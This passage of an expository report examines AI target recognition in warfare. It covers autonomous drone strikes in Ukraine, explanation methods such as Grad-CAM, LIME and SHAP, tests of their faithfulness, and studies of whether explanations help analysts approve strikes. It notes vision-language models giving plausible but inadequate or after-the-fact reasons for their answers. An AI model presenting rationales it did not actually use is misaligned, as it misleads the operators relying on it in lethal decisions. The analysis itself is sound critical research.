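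The two figures measure different things, however. Twenty seconds is one officer's description of the attention he gave to each target, while 86 seconds is an average interval between targets for a whole military. Ten people reviewing targets in parallel around the clock could have spent about 14 minutes on each one, and 100 people could have spent almost two and a half hours. "Help identify" is also vague. The chatbot may have found new targets in intelligence reports, or ranked and described targets already on a planners' list. The 86-second average shows a fast pace, but not how many suggestions were wrong or how well anyone checked them.

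In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviews Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country aircraft experiment and is a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are not ready to run autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon was not using them for this. He worries more about senior commanders who look at dashboards like Maven's and trust the recommendations too much. He argues that operators in the field have training and standard procedures to protect them from this mistake, but senior leaders may have neither.

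Horowitz gives no example of a commander misled by a dashboard, so this concern is plausible but undocumented. The air-defence record is of limited help here because it mostly covers the people at the radar screen, who were closer to the original evidence than a general reading a summary would be.

### Drones with no one watching

Drones in Ukraine usually rely on machine vision only for the last part of an attack, when they lock on to a target that an operator has already picked. This keeps them on course if jamming cuts the radio link. In two reported cases, the drones made the final choice of target themselves.

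The earlier case is a 2024 test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats an account that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave New Scientist. Ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a mode in which they attacked whatever they found in a set area. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Piloted drones that inspected the area afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

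This claim comes from a single manufacturer with a commercial interest in the technology. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that the technology site Ars Technica treated the claim as unconfirmed and noted that nobody knows how the drones compared with human pilots. The article also cites a Ukrainian commander who said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans drones from making the final decision to attack people, though officials were discussing looser rules with industry.

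If the story is true, the operators knew the area and time of the attack but, like others who only set limits before launch, never saw the classifier's labels. The later inspection found some of the dead but could not show whether the drones had mistaken anything for a target or overlooked real ones.

The later case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They said the drone had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for contacting an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in its group was sending radio signals. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, where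 it looks for an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

The evidence comes from one party to the war. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other wrecked drones, but the article did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but the account of how the drone chose its target is inferred from its code.

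Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, stresses that the operators in this case "selected a target category, not a victim". He also argues that when drones fly without a link, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. This slightly overstates the problem, because the computer in this case was not encrypted. According to the Ukrainian account, experts could view the terrain images stored for navigation and read from the code which kinds of target the drone had learned to attack. They apparently could not recover the label or score it had computed in its last seconds.

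The deaths also do not appear to have resulted from a wrong label. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that it exploded near civilians sheltering there. The drone's classifier may have been excellent at recognising propane tanks. Even an operator who understood it completely would still have needed to know about the wall and the people behind it before launch.

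## What do explanation methods reveal about a classifier?

An analyst who doubts the label "missile launcher, 0.92" may want to know why the classifier produced it. Explanation methods give an account of why a model produced an output. Most work on a trained network that wasn't designed to be readable, and explain one output at a time. Stramandinoli and colleagues argue that target recognition needs explanations of individual outputs because an operator has to verify a particular target. They also favour methods that need only a classifier's inputs and outputs, since the best classifiers change constantly and vendors may keep secret how their classifiers work.

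"Why?" can mean several things. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, list "how", "why", "why not" and "what if" among the questions that explanations address. The main families of methods answer different ones:

| Method | What the analyst might see | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A red patch over the tube | Which parts of the image raised the score? |
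| Feature attribution | "Tube +0.61, cab +0.21" | How much did each part add? |
| Counterfactual | "Without the tube it would be called a truck" | What would have changed the label? |
| Similar examples | Five launchers from the training data | Which training images look most like this one to the network? |
| Named concepts | "Launcher scores depend strongly on tubes" | Do the attributes that people use matter to the classifier? |
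| Readable model | "Tube: yes. Axles: four. Result: launcher" | How did the model reach this label? |

### Heat maps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a heat-map method that is still in wide use. It starts from a late layer of the network, which holds many feature maps. Each is a small grid of numbers showing where in the image one feature is strong. The software calculates how much the raw score y for "missile launcher" would rise if the value in each cell of feature map k rose slightly. The average of these slopes is the map's weight:

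α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k(i, j) is the value in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The heat map is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative results set to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose there are only two feature maps. One responds to long cylinders and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to flat walls and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell over the tube, their values are 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a cell over the warehouse, their values are 0 and 3, which gives −0.6, and the method sets negative totals to zero. The analyst sees red on the tube and nothing on the warehouse, although the warehouse wall lowered the score.

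The grid is coarse, often 14 cells by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used the same grid size, and each cell covered 16 × 16 pixels, too large to separate the fingers of a hand. A vehicle 40 pixels long would span two or three such cells, so the red patch could not separate the tube from the cab. Enlarging the vehicle before classification makes each cell cover less of it but adds no detail to the picture.

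Grad-CAM can also miss objects. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, cite a scene with five aircraft in which Grad-CAM marked only one. They attribute this to its averaging step, which gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image.

### Hiding parts of the image

Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed, needs only the scores. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. After the classifier has scored every copy, LIME fits a simple sum to the scores:

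g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + …

Each entry of z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. LIME chooses the weights w that minimise Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where f is the classifier's score and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The display then highlights the patches with the largest weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum may fit the classifier badly, and that patches can't explain a label that depends on the tone of the whole picture. If a classifier tends to label hazy images "missile launcher", no single patch will explain that label. LIME also picks its copies at random, so two runs on the same image can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

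SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The share of part i, its Shapley value, is:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other parts, where |S| is the number of parts in the group and n is the total number of parts. This is equivalent to adding the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when part i is added.

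Suppose the launcher score is 0.10 with the tube and cab both hidden, 0.60 with only the tube visible, 0.20 with only the cab visible and 0.92 with both visible. The tube adds 0.50 if it is revealed first and 0.72 if it is revealed second, an average of 0.61. The cab adds 0.10 if it is revealed first and 0.32 if it is revealed second, an average of 0.21. The starting 0.10 plus these two averages equals 0.92, the score with both parts visible.

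Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive division has three properties they consider desirable. Two of these are that the shares add up to the output and that a part's share never falls when the model changes so that the part adds more. But computing the shares exactly requires scoring every combination of parts. Fifty patches have more than 10^15 combinations, so software scores only a sample. The software also often assumes that the parts vary independently, although the tubes and cabs of real launchers do not.

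The results of both methods depend on what replaces the hidden part of an image. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out a patch of farmland in an aerial photograph, the score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The rise is more likely to have happened because the black rectangle was unfamiliar input than because the farmland had counted against the label. Klotz and colleagues add that a value of zero has no physical meaning in thermal images. In radar images, a black area normally means a shadow or a smooth surface, so blacking out the tube may add a false shadow to the vehicle.

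### Counterfactuals, examples and concepts

A counterfactual describes a change that would have produced another label. In the example above, hiding the tube lowers the launcher score to 0.20. If the score for "truck" rises to 0.75, the software can report that it would have labeled the vehicle a truck without the tube. Stramandinoli and colleagues describe a more realistic version called StylEx, which uses an image generator to alter one attribute at a time and shows the resulting pictures.

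Two analysts might argue about a doubtful vehicle in a similar way. However, several counterfactuals can be true at once. Replacing the concrete under the vehicle with mud might also change the label to "truck", and an analyst who sees only the counterfactual about the tube would not learn that the classifier also depends on the ground.

Showing an analyst similar training images could reveal what a classifier relies on. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists such "exemplars" among the alternatives to attribution. In one common design, software compares the vehicle's feature values with those of the training images and displays the nearest matches. If all the matches are launchers parked on concrete, the analyst has a reason to look again. But a close match doesn't prove that those images caused the label, and an army may not want to send its training images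 to the front.

Concept methods test whether a classifier responds to attributes that people have named. For TCAV, another method that Stramandinoli and colleagues review, someone collects pictures with and without tubes. The software finds the direction in the network's feature values that separates the two groups, then checks how often a shift in that direction raises the launcher score. The result describes launcher images in general rather than the vehicle by the warehouse. It also depends on people choosing the right concepts, so a developer who doesn't suspect that the classifier relies on concrete will not test for it. A related method, ACE, finds recurring image segments automatically, but they may not mean anything to a person.

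### Models built to be readable

Engineers can also build a model that needs less explaining. In one design, a network identifies attributes, such as a tube and the number of axles, and written rules turn these into a label. The analyst can check each attribute against the picture but cannot tell how the network derived it from the pixels.

Other designs, such as the one in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), keep image patches separate so that people can trace each patch's influence on the output. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) applies interpretable design to radar target recognition.

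The usual objection to readable classifiers is that they are less accurate. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) write in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that complex models often achieve higher accuracy than simple ones. A readable launcher classifier that makes twice as many mistakes would not be worth using, but one that makes slightly more could be if analysts catch the extra mistakes. Only a test on the particular task can show how many more mistakes it makes and whether analysts catch them.

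### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. It is hard to measure because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains, people can mark where an object is but not which evidence a network used. For a bad classifier that depends on the concrete, a heat map covering the concrete may be accurate and one centred on the tube may be wrong.

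In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. This erases what the network learned, so a faithful map should change drastically. Maps from Grad-CAM and maps of plain gradients (how much the score would change with each pixel) did change. Maps from Guided Backprop and from Guided Grad-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM that Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed to show fine detail, barely changed.

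The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Such a map would show the analyst a clear outline of the vehicle whether or not the classifier had learned anything about launchers. Some other methods were harder to judge by eye. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been given random weights, even though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

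In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that these results depend on the task. When an image contains one object, almost any map will highlight it. The study therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. This is a good defence of the method for crowded scenes, but it helps the analyst less because her classifier usually receives a cropped picture of one vehicle.

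Passing is also a low bar, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. A stricter test, called deletion, removes the patches that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran it on a network that classifies breast scans. They summarised each result as an average score during deletion, so lower values are better:

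| Order in which patches disappear | Patches painted black | Patches left out of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the patches were painted black, the heat maps did no better than a random order, or barely better. When the network skipped the patches instead, all three were clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on how the test removes patches, but the same two methods led in every version, with nearly equal scores. More worryingly, a badly designed test can make a useful map look worthless. HiResCAM, designed to be a more faithful Grad-CAM, did worse here. However, the scan classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the order might differ for a better one.

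Poolpol and colleagues also point out that some attention-based maps are the same for every class, so they can't show why the classifier labelled an object "missile launcher" rather than "truck".

Neater maps are not necessarily more accurate. The sign-language study compared Grad-CAM with a variant whose maps fitted tightly around the fingers, and judged Grad-CAM's broader maps more accurate because the network used the whole hand. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One test checks whether the shares add up to the change in the output, but some methods pass it only because their formulas force the shares to add up. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor describes the test.

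### When explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on the same outputs. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the image patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, produced rankings that were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

The second figure probably exaggerates the practical problem because it counts every pixel equally, including thousands with almost no influence, whose order hardly matters. The agreement between LIME and SHAP is also weaker support than it seems. Both methods hide patches of the image and measure how the score changes, so an unsuitable filler colour could distort both results in the same way.

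Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled such disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods give matching explanations. This would spare analysts from seeing conflicting explanations, but the matching explanations could still be wrong.

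### Explanations in words

An analyst might prefer a written explanation to a heat map. An early attempt to produce one, *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models* (2023), gave ChatGPT a written description of a heat map and asked what might be wrong with the network. ChatGPT suggested a "lack of attention to distinguishing features", which would fit almost any classifier. Because it had only the description to work from, it could do little more than guess.

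Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can give a label and a reason together. In *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of these models, none specialised in infrared, on 680 multiple-choice questions about infrared images. On average, the models answered 72% correctly, but 37% of the correct answers came with inadequate reasons. Many explanations relied on colour or texture, which an infrared image does not record, or never mentioned heat.

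Individual models varied widely around this average, from inadequate reasons for about 4% of GPT-5.5's correct answers to 88% for the weakest model, InternVL3-1B. More accurate models generally gave better reasons, so newer ones may do better. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, both among the 11 models, graded the answers, so each helped to grade its own. Huang and colleagues checked the grades against human judgements of only 48 answers.

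Even a perfect result would not establish faithfulness, because the graders judged whether a reason was good evidence, not whether the model had used it. Huang and colleagues also built a feedback loop that rewrote explanations while keeping every answer fixed. In one setting, the share of correct answers with acceptable reasons rose from 88% to 95% by the loop's own scoring rules. The new reasons cannot have produced those answers, because the answers already existed. If a program labels a vehicle a launcher and gives the explanation "because of the warm engine behind the cab", the analyst can check whether the engine is warm, but she doesn't know whether its warmth affected the label.

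### Radar, infrared and sonar

When a heat map highlights part of an ordinary photograph of a vehicle, an analyst can at least see what is there. A radar image of the same vehicle consists of bright spots and shadows, and the brightest spot may come from a corner between two metal plates. If the heat map highlights that spot, even an expert may see no reason to associate it with a launcher.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, compared heat maps for a network that recognises three kinds of ship and aircraft in satellite radar images. The areas highlighted by Grad-CAM spread too widely and sometimes included the background. Those highlighted by their own method covered the ships almost completely, including the bow and stern, and they conclude that their method reflects the network's attention more accurately.

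The comparison doesn't establish this, because it used 14 images, which the researchers judged by eye, and included no deletion or randomisation test. Their method also multiplies the feature maps by the radar image, so bright parts of a ship will tend to stand out just because they are bright. Grad-CAM's highlighting of the background may even have been correct, since radar classifiers often use the ground around a vehicle.

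*High-resolution and reliable automatic target recognition based on photonic ISAR imaging system* (2022) applied three explanation methods to inverse synthetic aperture radar (ISAR) images and found that the network relied mostly on the targets' outlines. *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (Bayer, Münch and Arens, 2021) found that heat maps for object detectors differed between infrared and visible images of the same scenes. An analyst who has learned to read heat maps for one kind of image may therefore misread those for the other.

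The sonar evidence is the most puzzling. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) describes a network trained to recognise ships, planes, mines, fish, human bodies and empty seabed. For a sunken plane, a variant of LIME marked the tail, nose and parts of the wings and ignored the shadow. For mines, fish and bodies, the areas it marked missed the object, even though the network had correctly labelled every test image of a mine, fish or body.

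Natarajan and Nambiar blame poor training data. They had only 34 original images of bodies and expanded them to 498 before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same image could end up in both. The network may have learned to recognise the images' backgrounds, in which case the explanations exposed a serious fault. Alternatively, LIME may have failed on sonar images. An operator looking for mines would need to know which happened, but the pictures alone don't show this.

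Explanations can also be too slow for an analyst who has ten seconds per label. Natarajan and Nambiar's took about 20 seconds with one group of settings and 150 with another. Grad-CAM is much faster because it needs only one run of the network and part of a backward calculation.

### The case against existing explainers, and the reply

Stramandinoli and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods are inadequate for target recognition. They trained a network to count aircraft engines in satellite images, as a readable stand-in for a secret classifier, and applied Grad-CAM to it. Some of the resulting maps sensibly highlighted wings, tails and engines, but others highlighted a single wing, or the edge of the picture with almost no aircraft in it. A similar network for counting tail fins produced few clear hot spots and did not seem to work properly.

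More broadly, the researchers argue that LIME, SHAP and heat maps rank pixels or patches, not the attributes that operators use. Concept methods come closer to those attributes, but they need either hand-made examples or luck in finding concepts that people recognise. The researchers suggest linking networks to written stores of knowledge about objects, though in current versions an expert still has to select the relevant knowledge by hand.

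The odd maps are weaker evidence than this argument. Stramandinoli and colleagues chose the examples themselves and did not test them on operators, and a strange map may reflect a badly trained network rather than a bad explanation method. The stand-in also learned from labelled images, so even a perfect explanation of it might not apply to the secret classifier.

Defenders reply that these tools have already exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for Relative Pose Estimation of a Non-Cooperative Spacecraft* (2021) describes a network that sometimes classified a satellite in thermal images as facing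 exactly the wrong way. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied heavily on the solar panels, which supported the developers' suspicion that the errors arose because the panels are symmetrical and the pattern on their front disappears in thermal images.

This is good evidence that explanations can help developers, although they need skill to use them. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists understood the tools poorly and could not use them effectively to find faults. Skilled developers can test what a heat map suggests. If it highlights concrete, they can blank out the ground in a thousand images, measure the loss of accuracy and retrain the network. The analyst, who has one picture of one vehicle, cannot run that experiment or change the classifier before she has to answer.

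## Do explanations help people judge targets better?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. To find out, researchers have to show explanations to some people and not to others, then compare how many decisions each group gets right, but many measure something easier. Zhang and colleagues cite a list of four common measures: the quality of the explanation, users' satisfaction with it, their understanding of how the system works, and their performance. An explanation can score well on the first three without improving performance. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and noted that the maps often raised people's stated trust in a classifier without improving their work with it.

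### Strike decisions by Israeli military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the experiments closest to the analyst's job. Schneier (2026) reproduces its abstract in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system that supports military targeting decisions, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property). Adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, made people evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

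In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. It matches this one so closely that it is very probably the same experiment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, uses the result to argue against colleagues who assume that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a machine recommends, but he also notes that it comes from a single study with clear limitations.

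The participants' decisions had no real consequences. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the three researchers' project page at the University of Haifa, describes the plan as an experimental survey in which military personnel assess target intelligence in simulated scenarios. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether people behave in a study as they would in war, given reports that people using Lavender approved targets in 20 seconds.

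What counted as an explanation also matters. Another reader, who cites the paper's figures by page, writes that the scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. If so, participants saw some of the intelligence behind a recommendation, which is different from an account of how the software weighed it. Seeing that intelligence helps a person judge the target independently. It could also explain why the difference between human and machine sources disappeared, since someone who can read the evidence has less reason to care who compiled it. The same description suggests that the explained and unexplained scenarios were in separate experiments, in which case other differences between the experiments could account for part of the change.

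Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but a comparison with human analysts can't rule it out. Suppose participants approve 80% of unjustified strikes that a human analyst proposes and 70% of those that software proposes. They would show algorithm aversion while still approving most of the software's mistakes.

### More approvals or better ones?

The Israeli study's reported results concern approvals, and a higher approval rate can mean either that an explanation only made people readier to approve or that it helped them tell right labels from wrong ones. Suppose again that the analyst reviews 200 "missile launcher" labels, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong, and that she judges four in five correctly without an explanation. The table shows what might happen with an invented explanation of each kind.

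| What the analyst sees | Right labels approved | Wrong labels approved | All approvals | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 144 | 4 | 148 | 80% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Explanation that makes her readier to approve | 166 | 8 | 174 | 89% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Explanation that helps her tell vehicles apart | 166 | 2 | 168 | 92% | 2.7 | −0.1 |

Both explanations raise her approvals by a similar amount, but one doubles the number of wrong labels she approves and the other halves it. Researchers who counted only approvals could hardly tell the two explanations apart.

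Measuring accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. In the middle row, the analyst is no better at recognising launchers, but her share of correct decisions still rises from 80% to 89% because most of the labels were right. If she approved every label without looking, she would reach 90%. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels, or at least compare the person with the classifier working alone.

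Strike decisions are even harder to score, because approval depends on how much civilian harm a person will accept as well as on what the target is. Many scenarios may have no agreed right answer. The same reader reports that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary and people with conservative politics approved more strikes, though neither trait makes anyone better at interpreting intelligence.

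Müller found that in other fields, people who used heat maps usually did no better than the classifier alone. In the few studies where they did better, similar gains appeared without heat maps or with deliberately useless ones. Müller also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which pooled experiments on many kinds of explanation. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people who had no AI, but not people who had the advice without explanations, so the benefit seems to have come from the advice.

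### Finding faults and naming objects

The 68 studies in Müller's review appeared between 2016 and early 2024. More than half used Grad-CAM, and most explained older kinds of image network, so the results may not carry over to the written explanations that newer models produce. Of the 47 studies that compared heat maps against no explanation, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 33 no effect in at least one, and 14 harm in at least one. Müller warns against reading much into these counts, because they don't reflect the size or consistency of the effects.

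The results make more sense once the studies are split by task. Heat maps often helped when people had to judge the classifier, for example by working out whether it relied on an accidental cue, but seldom when they had to judge the picture, as the analyst does.

The best evidence that explanations help comes from experiments on finding faults in classifiers. Two years after their randomisation tests of heat maps, Adebayo and other colleagues asked people whether they would recommend a classifier for sale. With heat maps, people were less likely to recommend one that relied on an accidental cue and more likely to recommend a sound one, although they did not reject the faulty classifier outright. In a later experiment, the maps helped people notice accidental cues but did not help when the training labels had been wrong or the images differed from the training data, because people tended to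 ignore the maps and look only at the labels. A developer might therefore spot that a launcher classifier relies on concrete, but the same display would give little warning to an analyst whose drone has moved to an unfamiliar town.

Colin and colleagues ran three experiments in which people predicted which label a network would give. How much heat maps helped depended on the kind of fault. They helped when the network relied on an accidental cue, and when it had learned to separate two similar kinds of leaf, but not when it kept confusing two classes that looked alike, such as two species of fox. If a classifier confuses launchers with crane lorries because both have a long cylinder above the bed, its heat maps will probably cover the cylinder on both and not help the analyst predict its label.

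Heat maps helped very little when people had to name the object themselves. Nguyen and colleagues asked people whether everyday objects matched a given label, and the maps did not improve their answers, perhaps because the task was too easy to leave much room for help. But on a harder task, telling apart closely related animals in images altered to fool the network, people did worse with the maps. Müller suggests that the maps nudged people who did not know the animals into agreeing with the network even when it was wrong.

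Chu and colleagues asked people to estimate the age of a face. Heat maps did not make the estimates more accurate, and deliberately distorted maps produced about the same accuracy as normal ones. People presumably already knew to look at the wrinkles. Their difficulty was turning wrinkles into a number of years, and highlighting the wrinkles does not help with that.

A heat map should be most useful to someone who doesn't know where to look. Older experiments on visual inspection support this, since marking the right part of an image consistently helped people find targets. But the analyst's detector has already drawn a box around the vehicle, so a heat map that highlights part of the box narrows her search only slightly.

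Chess players in an experiment by Puri and colleagues had to search much more widely, across a whole board of pieces. One kind of map helped them choose better moves, but two others made their choices worse by highlighting too much or too little. Players also tended to miss important pieces that the map didn't highlight. An analyst who concentrates on a highlighted tube could similarly overlook a construction company's name on the cab door.

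### Doctors and mine hunters

Richard and colleagues found that heat maps did not make professionals more accurate at classifying sonar images of underwater mines, although experts might be expected to benefit more from explanations than the public does. Müller's review lists the experiment among three in which explanations slowed people down or overloaded them. This is a single study, but it is the only one in the review that used sonar, and the closest to military target recognition with a sensor other than an ordinary camera.

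There is more evidence from medicine, and it is not much better. Sayres and colleagues gave doctors a network's assessment of eye photographs, with or without a heat map, to help them diagnose diabetic eye disease. The maps improved accuracy for patients who had the disease but reduced it for healthy patients, because they led doctors to diagnose a disease that was not there. The equivalent mistake in targeting is approving a civilian lorry as a launcher, so an average over both groups of patients would hide the result that matters most.

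In a more favourable result, Jungmann and colleagues found that radiologists became more accurate when they saw heat maps together with the network's predictions and confidence scores. They did not improve with the maps alone, so it is hard to attribute much of the gain to the maps. In a study by Famiglini and colleagues, radiologists looking for broken bones did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones, and the detail mattered mainly to the more experienced radiologists. This effect of experience is a reason to doubt that results from the public apply directly to experts. However, the study compared one kind of heat map with another, so it doesn't show that either is better than no map.

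Such studies are rare. At least 42 of the 68 used laypeople, and another 11 probably did too, though they did not describe their participants. Only six tested experts in the subject of the images. The specialist material was medical images in six studies, sonar in one and chess positions in one, and Müller excluded video, so these studies provide no evidence on drone footage or radar. Only ten studies measured how long people took, which is too few to say much about an analyst with ten seconds per label. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still described the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

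### Why a wrong label can look well explained

A heat map shows which parts of an image contributed to a label, but not how the network used them. If the classifier labels a drilling rig "missile launcher", the map will probably highlight the rig's long mast. The highlighted area looks sensible because a mast resembles a launch tube, but that resemblance caused the mistake.

The effect on the odds is easy to work out. With one launcher per 100 vehicles, a camera score of 0.92 gave a probability of about 10% that the vehicle was a launcher. Suppose that 95% of the launchers with this score have a heat map centred on a long cylinder, and so do 95% of the other vehicles with this score. The likelihood ratio of the map is then

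P(map on cylinder | launcher) / P(map on cylinder | other vehicle) = 0.95 / 0.95 = 1

and the probability stays at 10%. An analyst who becomes more confident because the map "makes sense" has gained confidence without gaining information. She will approve more right labels and more wrong ones.

Müller cites work by Ray and colleagues in which people tended to infer that a network was right when its map highlighted informative parts of the image. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed maps could lead people to agree with a network whether or not it was correct. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, maps led people to accept wrong answers, probably because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost identical.

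Heat maps can also undo the benefit of a confidence score. In a study by Cau and colleagues, people who saw heat maps agreed more often with a network's unconfident answers, and less often with its confident ones, than people who saw none. If the analyst behaved similarly, a neat red patch might persuade her to approve a launcher label with a score of 0.55 that she would otherwise have questioned.

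A strange heat map can be much more informative than a sensible one. If the red patch lies on the concrete beside the vehicle, and this happens more often with wrong labels than with right ones, its likelihood ratio is below 1 and the analyst should become less confident in the label. This fits Müller's finding that heat maps helped people judge the classifier mostly on images it had got wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that the maps correct a natural assumption that images easy for a person are also easy for a network. But many mistakes come with a sensible map. Müller also found that when people had to judge the picture instead of the classifier, heat maps helped only if the classifier was right.

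### Explanations an operator can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in another review that Müller cites, found that explanations generally failed to improve people's decisions with AI. They proposed that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For example, most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone told that the answer is 89 and 97 can confirm it within a minute by multiplying them. A confidence score of 0.99 would give them much less assurance than the multiplication does.

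For an operator with a queue of labels, checking an explanation must also be quicker than identifying the vehicle unaided. Suppose she needs 40 seconds to identify a vehicle from the video and eight seconds to check an explanation. For 200 labels, identifying the vehicles would take about two and a quarter hours, and checking the explanations about 27 minutes. If each check also took 40 seconds, she could ignore the explanations without losing any time.

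In the invented case, suppose the explanation highlights the cylinder on the vehicle's bed. The analyst zooms in and looks for a hinge at the rear, hydraulic arms to raise the tube and a sealed cap at its end. She has to look for parts that distinguish launchers from similar vehicles, because the drainage pipe is a cylinder too. If she sees these parts on nine in ten of the launchers with a score of 0.92, and mistakenly thinks she sees them on one in ten of the other vehicles with that score, her check has a likelihood ratio of 9. Seeing them raises the odds that the vehicle is a launcher from 11.5 to 99 to 103.5 to 99, and the probability from about 10% to 51%. This is a large gain for a few seconds' work, but the label is still about as likely to be wrong as right.

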